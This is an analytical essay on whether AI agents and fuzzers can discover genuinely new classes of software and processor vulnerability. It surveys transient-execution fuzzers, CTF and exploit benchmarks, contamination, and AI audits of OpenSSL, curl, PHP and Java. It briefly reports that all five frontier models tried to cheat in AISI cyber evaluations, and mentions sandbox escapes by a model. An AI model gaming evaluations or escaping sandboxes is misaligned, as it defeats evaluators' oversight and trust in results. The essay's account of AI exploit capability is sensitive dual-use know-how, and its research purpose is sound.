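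None of the eight is a class by the test used here. They exploit the same assumption as Spectre, and the researchers tried them on only two designs, both from Intel. Just two of the eight worked on both. To show that one could be used in an attack, the researchers read a value they had chosen from kernel memory, but first they switched off the Linux defence that grew out of KAISER. They argue, plausibly, that this defence blocks only one step of the attack and that other software may still be exposed, but they did not demonstrate an attack that gets past existing protections. The two mechanisms that worked on both designs are reasonable candidates for new techniques, while there is less evidence that the other six are reusable.

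The search was cheap, apart from the hardware. The researchers used only one commercial AI service, a model that turns instruction sequences into lists of numbers for the agent, and it cost $2.46.

### TREVEX and FP-DSS

TREVEX, the tool Weber and colleagues presented in May 2026, works without the chip's design or a leakage model. According to SecWest's *TREVEX and VVI* (2026), the tool runs an attacking program and a victim on the same processor core and has both execute the same or similar instructions. This fills the core's hidden buffers with the victim's data, so nobody needs to know which buffers matter. The tool's oracle checks whether the cache shows traces of more than one result for an operation that can officially have only one. If it does, data has come from somewhere it shouldn't have.

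The researchers ran TREVEX on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin, for about 25 hours each. On each chip, it covered 14,000 instructions with 100 test cases apiece and repeated every test 100 times, for a total of 140 million executions per chip and 2.8 billion in all.

The main discovery was Floating Point Divider State Sampling, or FP-DSS. The unit that divides fractional numbers in some AMD processors keeps data from earlier calculations, and an attacker can get that data into work the processor later discards. According to *TREVEX*, an ordinary program or even a malicious website can use this to read data from other programs and from the operating system. AMD (2026) still rated the severity as low, at 2.0, because the data that can leak is constrained and privileged software seldom does this kind of arithmetic. AMD says that operating systems can stop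 the leak by changing one processor setting.

FP-DSS is a new flaw that people had missed for years in widely sold chips. But it affects only AMD's Zen and Zen+ designs, and tests on other makers' processors did not find it. Earlier attacks had already taken stale data from other parts of a processor in a similar way. FP-DSS is therefore a new instance of a known class, although it could count as a new technique if researchers find that other makers' division units leak too.

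The public code page for CISPA's tool *Trevex* also lists as "novel" any new variant and any known flaw found on a design where nobody had reported it. Two of its entries are known flaws found on other Intel and Zhaoxin chips, so they are new instances. Another is a new trigger for floating-point value injection, a flaw in which a processor briefly passes on the wrong result of a calculation. Because the trigger works on AMD designs from Zen to Zen 5, it counts as a technique, though a modest one.

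The researchers first reported that trigger as a new issue, but AMD placed it under a CVE record from 2021 and said that its existing guidance still applied. SecWest considers this defensible, since software that fully followed the guidance was safe. However, some developers may have guarded only against the narrower trigger that everyone was discussing in 2021, so a variant filed under an existing record could still get past their defences.

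### Whether a tool could have found Spectre before 2018

The tools that search for transient leaks date from after 2018, and most of them search where researchers learned to look from Spectre and Meltdown. Michael Schwarz, one of Meltdown's discoverers, worked on both Transynther and TREVEX. TREVEX's methods draw on insights from earlier attacks, according to its abstract. Rediscovering Meltdown is a useful check that these tools work, but it is weak evidence that they would have found it first.

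Transynther could not have discovered Meltdown, because it needs a Meltdown-type attack to start from. A tool like Osiris could have been built before Meltdown was known, but Fogh's comparable search program did not find it. Such a tool can show that an instruction leaves a measurable trace, but chip makers already tolerated many such traces. To find Meltdown, the tool would also have had to put a secret on one side of a security boundary and test whether the trace revealed it on the other.

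Revizor's kind of oracle is a better candidate. Since the early 1980s, computer scientists have had a formal definition of confidentiality: changing a secret must not change what an outsider can observe. The definition contains nothing about prediction, discarded work or caches. In 2014, when a precise test of the cache's contents was also available, someone could have written this rule down for a processor and run random programs until one exposed a violation.

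There is some experimental support for this. In *Phantom Trails*, de Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues warn that processor fuzzers rely on templates of known vulnerabilities and so risk overfitting to them. Their tool uses no templates and tests a chip's design before manufacture. They report that it reliably detected all the Spectre and Meltdown variants known on BOOM, an open-source processor, within 24 hours. It also found a new variant, in which an attacker misleads the processor through a nearby instruction. This variant is specific to BOOM, so it is a new instance of a known class.

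The experiment removes the templates but still relies on some hindsight. Its designers built a detector specifically for transient leaks because they knew such leaks existed. They also had the complete chip design. In 2014, Intel had the complete designs of its own processors, but outsiders did not.

Fogh got his negative result from a single simplified experiment. Random testing might have had an advantage, because a tool would have tried many versions, with different instructions before and after the forbidden read, and continued after negative results. So a tool could probably have found Meltdown, and perhaps Spectre, some years earlier if someone had chosen the right rule to test and paid for the computing time.

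Downfall is an actual case in which existing tools missed an attack from a family that their designers knew well. Daniel Moghimi published the attack, which leaks data through an Intel instruction that gathers values from scattered places in memory, in August 2023. He had been the lead author of the Transynther work, and Transynther, Osiris and the first version of Revizor all existed by then. Yet CISPA describes TREVEX, which came three years later, as the first fuzzer to detect Downfall.

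Limited coverage may be part of the explanation. According to Tol and colleagues, earlier tools kept the search manageable by restricting the types of instruction or the length of each sequence. An oracle cannot detect a leak that the search never produces, which is one reason researchers have begun letting LLM agents choose the experiments. Some attacks also depend on more than instructions. TONTOU, for example, exploits a kind of interaction between hardware and the operating system's defences that Tol and colleagues did not explicitly explore.

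## What competitions and benchmarks can show

When a fuzzer finds nothing, its users can't tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none to find. In contests and benchmarks, the organisers know where the flaws are, so they can score an LLM agent's answers and compare its performance with that of people and older tools. But this also means that somebody already understands every flaw the agent is scored on.

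### How organisers build the tests

In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, the organisers write a program or website with a deliberate flaw and hide a piece of text, the flag, behind it. Players submit the flag to prove that they exploited the flaw. The puzzles can be extremely hard, and players sometimes find solutions the organisers did not intend, but the organisers had to understand a flaw well enough to plant it.

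Vulnerability benchmarks mostly use flaws that researchers have already found in real software. The agent works on the unpatched version and often gets substantial help. In CyberGym, the agent receives a general description of the weakness and must produce an input that triggers it. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, it must turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit.

A perfect score on such a test shows that an agent is very good with instances of known classes. It is almost no evidence that the agent can discover new classes, because the organisers could not have included a kind of flaw that nobody had thought of. The score does have some indirect relevance, because an agent will need practical skill to confirm an original idea. Fogh had the right idea about Meltdown but got the wrong answer from his experiment.

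### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that combined language models with fuzzers and other tools. The systems ran without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025). DARPA originally gave the total as 70 and later corrected it. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and also found one real bug in the database SQLite3 (DARPA, 2024).

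Most of the flaws planted in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge imitated old ones. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports 34 CWE types among them, including memory corruption and path traversal. Several teams gave their agents guidance based on CWE entries. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, proved flaws in 20 of the 25 most dangerous CWE categories, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*.

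The scoring also favoured familiar flaws. A team earned up to two points for an input that made a program crash or otherwise run abnormally, and up to six for a patch. Both scores fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. A team would have earned no more for a flaw of a new class than for an ordinary buffer overflow, and nothing if the flaw caused no visible failure.

To see how much the language models had added, Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer on the same planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The fuzzer's task was easier than that of the teams' systems, because the researchers aimed it only at the entry points that led to a flaw, yet the teams found 22 flaws it missed. Some of these required a valid PDF or spreadsheet, and others lay behind compression or text encoding that random changes rarely get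 through. A language model can read the code and work out what input the program expects.

That is an advance in finding instances, although for 15 of the 22 the organisers had shown the systems which code had just changed. The final ranking also depended heavily on reliability, since two of the leading systems stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied just the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

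The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counts 18, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The maintainers of one program found and fixed one of these flaws themselves at around the same time. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, 13 of them in PDFBox and POI, two Java libraries for handling documents.

These accidental finds are more relevant to novelty than the planted flaws, because nobody chose them in advance. DARPA reports only which programming languages they were in, and Zhang and colleagues withhold details while maintainers work on the unpatched ones. But the contest used the testing setup of OSS-Fuzz, which detects little except known kinds of error, so the accidental finds were almost certainly new instances of known classes.

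### Scores in 2026

*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests of 2025, ahead of 93% of the humans. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles it attempted from Cybench, a set of 40 taken from four CTFs, according to *Section 3: Cyber*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's own report.

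| Test | What the agent starts with | What it has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | CTF puzzles | Recover the flag | 100% of 35 puzzles (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CyberGym | A description of a known flaw | Trigger the flaw | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026) |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw | Build a working exploit | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw | Build a working exploit | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
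| CyberBench | Software with security bugs | Find and patch the bugs | 80.4% (Wonder, November 2026) |
| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated company network | Complete a 32-step attack | 6 of 10 attempts (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Cooling Tower | Access to a second simulated network | Complete the attack | 3 of 10 attempts (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The CyberGym score comes from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and the ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran those two tests without the safeguards that customers get. In early November, only about 2.5 percentage points separated the top three models on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 that month and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With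 Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

Several older tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag competitions may be approaching this point. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which benchmarks with scores near the maximum had hidden. If a test is too easy to measure differences in ordinary skill, it is even less useful for measuring originality.

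The last two rows of the table are cyber ranges, simulated networks built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to chain many steps to reach a goal. One range, The Last Ones, has four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI acknowledges that the ranges lack the defenders, security tools and penalties for raising an alarm that an attacker might meet in a real company. The ranges test planning and persistence, which research into new classes also requires, but AISI's experts planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them into a route.

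High scores can also come from shortcuts. AISI ran each of five leading models 475 times in its cyber evaluations and reported in July 2026 that all five had tried to cheat, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

### Language models against simple counts

These scores are hard to reconcile with *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, September 2025), which found that language models were no better at spotting vulnerable code than simple statistics such as the number of loops.

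Weissberg and colleagues used a dataset of 224,533 functions, the small units that make up a program, from 755 open-source projects. Of these functions, 6,062 were vulnerable. They trained five language models to identify the vulnerable ones: UniXcoder, PDBERT, LineVul, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2. They also tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, without training them for the task. For comparison, they built a much smaller classifier that used only 23 code metrics, which are measurements of a function's structure.

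Each method's score is its F1, which combines the share of vulnerable functions it flags with the share of its warnings that are correct. A method with 20% on both has an F1 of 20%. The best language model, UniXcoder, scored 20.7% and the metrics classifier 20.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-4o scored 5.3%, barely above the 4.4% for random guessing. A classifier given only the number of local variables in each function reached over 90% of the full metrics classifier's score.

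The researchers then looked at how the predictions changed when developers edited a function. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's predictions, 38% for PDBERT, 25% for LineVul, and almost none for the much larger CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2. The smaller models therefore seem to have relied partly on superficial clues, while it is less clear what the larger ones used.

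A long function with many variables is a sensible place to look for flaws, perhaps even of an unknown class. But a classifier that flags such a function can't identify what is wrong with it, so someone would still have to discover the flaw.

The study provides little evidence about current agents. Its models had to judge one function at a time, although a function's safety often depends on code elsewhere in the program, and they could not run anything to check whether a suspected flaw was real. LLM agents can read the rest of the program and run code, as the AI Cyber Challenge systems had already done a month before the study appeared. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra on known vulnerabilities, the model discovered two unknown ones and used them in its exploit.

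### Contamination

A model tested on published flaws may also have read the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. When Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Claude Fable 5.2 on coding tasks, it threw out 63 solutions because the model had recalled the original developers' fix (*Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*).

OpenAI had similar concerns about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra's score fell to 39.0%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when a step limit constrained it less.

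Memorised answers may explain part of the drop, but the two sets of flaws could also differ in difficulty. OpenAI warns that some of the newer flaws may not be exploitable in the way the test requires, in which case no agent could score 100%. With only 20 flaws, each is worth five percentage points.

Organisers can reduce contamination by using recent flaws, as OpenAI did, or by writing new ones, as DARPA's organisers mostly did. Neither approach tests whether a model can discover a new class of flaw. A flaw disclosed in August 2026 may be new to a model, but the model's training data probably describes many others of the same class.

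### What a fair test of novelty would need

None of these tests keeps an entire class of vulnerability out of the model's training data. A laboratory could do that by training a model only on text written before, say, 2017, and could then test whether the model discovers Spectre when given a processor from that period. Removing the Spectre papers from modern training data would not be enough, because operating-system settings, compiler options and comments in code also refer to the attack. A strict cutoff date avoids most of those leaks, but it also removes much of the text and code that make current models capable, so the model might fail simply because it was weak.

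Testers could instead use a technique that somebody has invented but not published, as Kettle has done with one of his own. This works with the strongest models available, and human experts who don't know the technique can attempt the same task. But each test requires a researcher willing to delay publication, and it stops being useful once the technique enters training data. It will also usually test whether AI auditors can find new techniques rather than new classes, because unpublished classes are so rare.

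In both designs, the testers know the answer and could easily give it away. If they hand the agent a precise cache timer and ask it to investigate work that the processor discards, they have already made most of the discovery. A fairer test would give the agent a wide range of tools and tell it only the security guarantee, for example that one program must not be able to read another's memory. Some systems should contain no hidden flaw, so that testers can measure how often the agent raises false alarms. In the AI Cyber Challenge, eight of the scored tasks had no planted flaw.

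Grading would take more work than in an ordinary benchmark. An agent might miss the hidden flaw but find a different new one, so experts would have to compare its findings with the published literature and check whether they apply to independently built systems. The testers would also need to repeat the exercise with several classes of vulnerability, since a single success could be luck.

A failure would be just as hard to interpret without a human comparison. Specialists knew the main ideas behind Meltdown by 2006 but did not find it until 2017, so an agent that misses it in a week has not done worse than they did.

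## What AI audits of real software have found

Audits of real software avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks, because nobody planted the flaws and a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. But nobody knows how many flaws the auditor missed.

An early success came from Big Sleep, an LLM agent built by Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database built into most phones and browsers, and that the developers had fixed it before it reached an official release. The engineers had shown the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked whether related problems remained, because programmers often repeat a mistake in nearby code. Starting from a known flaw reduces guesswork, but a successful search will then almost always find another flaw of the same kind.

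### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project announced twelve vulnerabilities in its encryption library, all found by an AI system from the startup AISLE. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the company's account. Three dated from 1998 to 2000, and one was older than OpenSSL, which had inherited it from an earlier library. Experts had audited this code for over two decades, and fuzzers had run on it for millions of processor hours.

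The most serious of the twelve was a buffer overflow in the code that reads one type of encrypted message. The US standards agency NIST rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. It was a new instance of one of the oldest classes of vulnerability. The age of the flaws shows that people and fuzzers had trouble finding them, but it doesn't show whether they were a new kind of flaw.

Vlcek reports in *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code* that AISLE went on to find 20 of the 23 previously unknown flaws in three consecutive OpenSSL security releases. Vlcek also describes a benchmark that AISLE built from 95 published flaws. The best traditional static analyser found 12.1% of them, while a small, cheap language model found 68% over four runs combined. The comparison favours AI, because AISLE's own AI system had found every flaw in the benchmark, and developers may already have fixed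 the flaws that static analysers can detect. But the gap is large, plausibly because a language model does not need a rule for each kind of flaw. That removes one obstacle to finding a new class, although a benchmark of published flaws cannot show whether the model would find one.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers early access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available.

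For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to check it, and reported either a flaw or nothing. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers told each agent to focus on a different file. The model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the agents started with the highest-rated files. A final agent judged whether each report was real and interesting, which removed technically valid bugs that would affect hardly anyone.

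By Anthropic's count, the search found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Those 198 may not be representative, since Anthropic sent the contractors its most severe findings first.

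Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic made the announcement, so outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic published a digital fingerprint of some of the unreleased reports, which will let it prove later that it already had them in April. It did describe three flaws in some detail:

- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, contained a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The code failed to check that one number was within range. An extreme value then caused an integer overflow, which made two contradictory conditions both appear true.
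- FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had been vulnerable for 16 years. It reserved one number to mean "nothing here", and an abnormal video could give a real part of the picture that same number. The program then wrote outside its allotted memory.
- A program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart also wrote outside its memory, even though its authors had used a language designed to prevent this. The flaw was in a part of the code that switches off the language's protection in order to communicate with the hardware.

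All three are new instances of known classes. Defenders can learn the most from the third, which shows a limit of the common defence against memory errors, though programmers already knew that such code needs special care.

The OpenBSD audit took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The FFmpeg audit took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

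Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. It produced 181 working exploits from a set of Firefox flaws, whereas Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts with the same set. One of its other exploits chained four browser vulnerabilities, and another took over a FreeBSD server through return-oriented programming. These attacks required great skill, and some may include a new technique, but the published descriptions mostly show the model combining known methods.

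Carlini and colleagues rightly argue that a model must have genuinely discovered an individual flaw if nobody knew about it before. But as with benchmarks of recent flaws, the model's training data will have described many other flaws of the same class.

The researchers also explain why most of the flaws they discuss are memory errors. Critical software is often written in languages that allow such errors, and those that remain after years of auditing are hard to find, so they make a good test. Memory errors are also easy to verify, and the team had a lot of experience with them. The mix of flaws therefore reflects what the researchers chose to look for as well as what the model could find.

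### Stenberg's verdict on curl

The best-known sceptical account comes from Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on more than 20 billion phones, cars, televisions and other machines. Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted but never received it, so someone who already had access scanned curl for him and sent a report in early May 2026.

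The scan covered about 178,000 lines of code and reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Stenberg and the rest of curl's security team spent several hours on them and concluded that only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms, but no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

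Scans of the code by other AI tools, namely AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities with their own CVE records. Stenberg acknowledged that these earlier tools had easier bugs to find. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been mainly marketing, though he thought modern AI tools were far better at finding security flaws than traditional code analysers.

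Stenberg said that AI tools find the usual, established kinds of error, and that his team had not seen an AI report a new kind of vulnerability.

Stenberg's testimony is valuable because he has read many AI-generated reports and has no AI system to sell. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs, and a single scan that somebody else ran may not show what the model can do. Stenberg acknowledged that the model might do much better on other code. The scan also used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants, which steered it towards known kinds of flaw.

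AI auditors were unlikely to find a new class in curl. Judging by how often new CWE entries appear, even an auditor as original as the whole human field would have only about a 3% chance of producing a new class among 100 findings. Stenberg's experience is therefore consistent both with AI auditors that never find new classes and with auditors that match human originality.

The project's second encounter with Anthropic's technology came in November, when the company's free scanning service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that his team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but much too eager to describe bugs as vulnerabilities. The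 project had also recently tightened its criteria for what counts as a vulnerability. He did not return to the question of novelty there, and nothing in his account suggests that any of the 45 was of a new kind.

In Anthropic's work on Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 reported 112 bugs, all of them real, according to Carlini and colleagues. Most of the gap between this and curl's 11% probably comes from different definitions of "real". A tool such as AddressSanitizer can automatically confirm that a program has misused its memory, but deciding whether a bug breaks a security guarantee usually takes a person who knows what the program is supposed to guarantee. By curl's count, 41 of the 45 reports did identify some kind of problem.

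### PHP and Java

The PHP programming language runs nearly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Both were memory-safety errors rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Governments advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline until they could install the fixes. Wikipedia suspended some of its services (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*), and researchers at the security company Wiz ranked the flaws among the most severe in the history of software.

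The security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had paid for the audit through a programme for open-source software. Wiz told Constantin that it had found both flaws independently some weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a Google model. But in the PHP Foundation's account, given in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), Calif discovered the flaws and Wiz was among those who verified them. If Wiz is right, this was a bug collision like the one over Meltdown, but because both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol, they were less independent than two teams working without AI would have been.

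Sabin reported that the flaws had been in PHP for decades. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until researchers using AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. Both accounts can be true if someone noticed an old error two years ago but didn't see how to exploit it. In that case, AI contributed much of what was missing when Cousins reported the format-string fault. Wiz said that showing the flaws were exploitable took an exceptionally complex series of steps. Fixing them took another two months because it required major changes to the core of PHP.

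Calif claimed a smaller role for AI than OpenAI did. It said it had used only generally available models with no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

The next case, a month later, was Java, which 90% of the 500 largest US companies use. Calif found a series of vulnerabilities in it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and told Oracle, which maintains the language, in October. According to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026), intelligence-sharing partners from five countries helped coordinate the fixes, along with Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Oracle released a critical update in November, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged companies to install it on every system that runs Java. TechSpot does not specify the kind of flaws, so they can't be graded here.

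OpenAI's own researchers also found two serious flaws in Chrome's V8 component using GPT-5.6-Cyber. An attacker could combine them to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026).

| Finding | Consequence or severity | Kind of flaw | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 2024 | Exploitable, fixed before release | Memory error | Instance |
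| OpenSSL, the worst of twelve, January 2026 | 9.8 out of 10 | Buffer overflow | Instance |
| OpenBSD, April 2026 | Lets an outsider crash a machine | Missing range check and integer overflow | Instance |
| FFmpeg, April 2026 | Not critical | Write outside allotted memory | Instance |
| curl, May 2026 | Low | An established kind, according to Stenberg | Instance |
| Chrome's V8, 2026 | Escape from the browser's sandbox | Memory corruption | Instances |
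| PHP, October 2026 | 9.2 out of 10 | Memory error | Instances |
| Java, November 2026 | Critical update | Not stated | Cannot be graded |

The table shows that severity and novelty are separate measures. A severity score depends on what an attacker gains and how easily, not on whether anyone has seen that kind of flaw before. The alarm over PHP also reflected how many websites use it, which is equally unrelated to novelty. New classes can look harmless at first, as SQL injection did to Microsoft. Most organisations sensibly rank their AI findings by severity, but this could easily put the first example of a new class near the bottom of the list.

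Anthropic's internal measure of progress has the same limitation. Anthropic runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level only once, and no higher, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs. That is a big increase in severity, but the scale would not register a flaw that causes no crash.

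### Counting AI-found flaws by kind

Tallies of AI-found flaws seem to contradict each other. Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, compared 186 such flaws with all 40,323 that had received CVE records in 2026 by the time of the study. Verma works for the security company Securin. Memory corruption made up 50.1% of the weaknesses in the AI-found group and 18.4% of those in the full set. Injection flaws, such as SQL injection, made up only 4.2% of the AI-found group but 23.0% of the full set. (The same article later gives slightly different figures, with memory corruption at 57.7% and 19.0%, but the pattern is the same.)

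Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also track flaws found by AI agents. According to Vlcek, the most common kind in their data is cross-site scripting, an injection flaw in which an attacker gets a website to run a malicious script in other visitors' browsers. Securin, by contrast, found injection flaws to be rare.

The two groups count differently, which is part of the explanation. Securin adds up whole families of weakness, while the Berkeley ranking lists each CWE entry separately. Memory corruption covers many entries, such as writing outside a block of memory or using memory after the program has freed it, but cross-site scripting is normally recorded under one. So cross-site scripting could be the most common entry even if memory errors were far more common as a family.

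But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In Securin's data, cross-site scripting is part of the 4.2% for injection. It could rank first there only if the 50.1% for memory corruption were split among at least twelve entries, none above 4.2%. That is unlikely, since a few kinds of memory error usually dominate. The two groups have probably collected different flaws. Securin used only 186 flaws, all publicly attributed to AI, so a few large audits of C programs could shift its percentages a lot.

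curl shows how much depends on the software. It is written in C, which allows memory errors, yet only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the project confirmed in 2026 were ones that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented, according to Stenberg. That is 17%, close to Securin's share for all software, even though many of the people who report flaws to curl now use AI. Years of fuzzing and careful engineering had presumably removed most of its memory errors before the AI tools arrived.

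Google compared vulnerabilities by their consequences rather than their type. Its analysts found that 50% of the flaws they considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that Google attributes much of the difference to researchers' tendency to aim their agents at critical infrastructure, where flaws are more likely to be serious, rather than scan software in general. Google also thinks public data undercounts AI discoveries, because nobody has to disclose which tools they used.

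Attackers seem to be interested in these flaws. In Securin's data, 15.6% of the AI-found flaws had a public exploit, compared with 4.1% of all flaws in 2026. Attackers had used only four of the AI-found flaws, or about 2%, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* describes a separate count that put the share at 1%. These numbers are too small to show much beyond the fact that AI-found flaws can be important.

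Google's analysts also said that AI was changing the types of vulnerability people discover (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*). The figures concern the mix of flaws and how dangerous they are, so they aren't evidence of new classes. A tally of this sort is a poor way to look for new classes, because the first example of one would probably be counted under one of CWE's broad headings and go unnoticed.

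The Berkeley group also lists kinds of flaw that AI agents seldom find. Vlcek mentions two, a form of path traversal and leaving private files open to the public, both of which are old and well understood. AI auditors evidently still often miss flaws in some known classes, although Vlcek says traditional scanners hardly ever find these flaws either.

### Has any audit produced a new class?

As far as the published details show, none of the audits described here has found a new class of vulnerability. No general-purpose model appears to have found a Spectre-like processor flaw by early December 2026 either. Among the year's main discoveries of such flaws, a purpose-built fuzzer found FP-DSS and two human researchers found TONTOU. Mythos Preview has produced new results in cryptography, but by analysing mathematical designs rather than auditing software.

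The absence of a new class means more if there have been many findings. If Anthropic's "thousands" means 3,000, an auditor that made original discoveries as often per finding as human researchers do would still have about a 40% chance of finding nothing that deserved a new CWE entry, and a higher chance of finding no new class. The details of most of the findings were also still secret when Anthropic reported them, so an unusual one could be among them, although Anthropic would have had good reason to mention it.

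The absence of processor flaws is even weaker evidence, because the agents in these audits had instructions to find a vulnerability in a particular program, and a processor flaw is not in the program. An agent that can run code could in principle time the cache and look for leaks, as Osiris and Revizor do, but these agents had no reason to do so given their instructions.

### What the auditors were asked to find

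The audits were designed to find serious flaws that developers could fix. Several of the features that make them good at this also make them less likely to find a new class of vulnerability.

Many audits began with known flaws. Google showed Big Sleep recent changes to the code, and the curl scan worked from curl's past vulnerabilities. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes an earlier audit of PHP, in which Calif gave Claude about 20 old security advisories and had it turn them into a list of kinds of bug to look for. That audit found a 21-year-old vulnerability, so the method works, but it involves showing the model in advance what a flaw looks like.

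Anthropic's search was more open, but each agent had one file to focus on. That is an efficient way to find a missing check, but it is less suited to finding an assumption that many systems share, because the assumption may not look wrong in any one file. With request smuggling, for instance, an agent that studied only one of the two machines might find nothing to report.

Anthropic's final agent then discards reports that it does not consider real and interesting. In OpenAI's programme, security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Maintainers need this filtering because many are volunteers, and large numbers of doubtful reports waste their time. But a filter has to rely on current opinion about what matters, which has been wrong about several new classes of vulnerability. The maintainers of Python's installer, for example,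 had documented the behaviour behind dependency confusion as intended. The curl team gave much the same reason for rejecting three of the five claims in May, and was very likely right. Over thousands of projects, though, rejecting every report of documented behaviour would occasionally discard one that deserved a second look.

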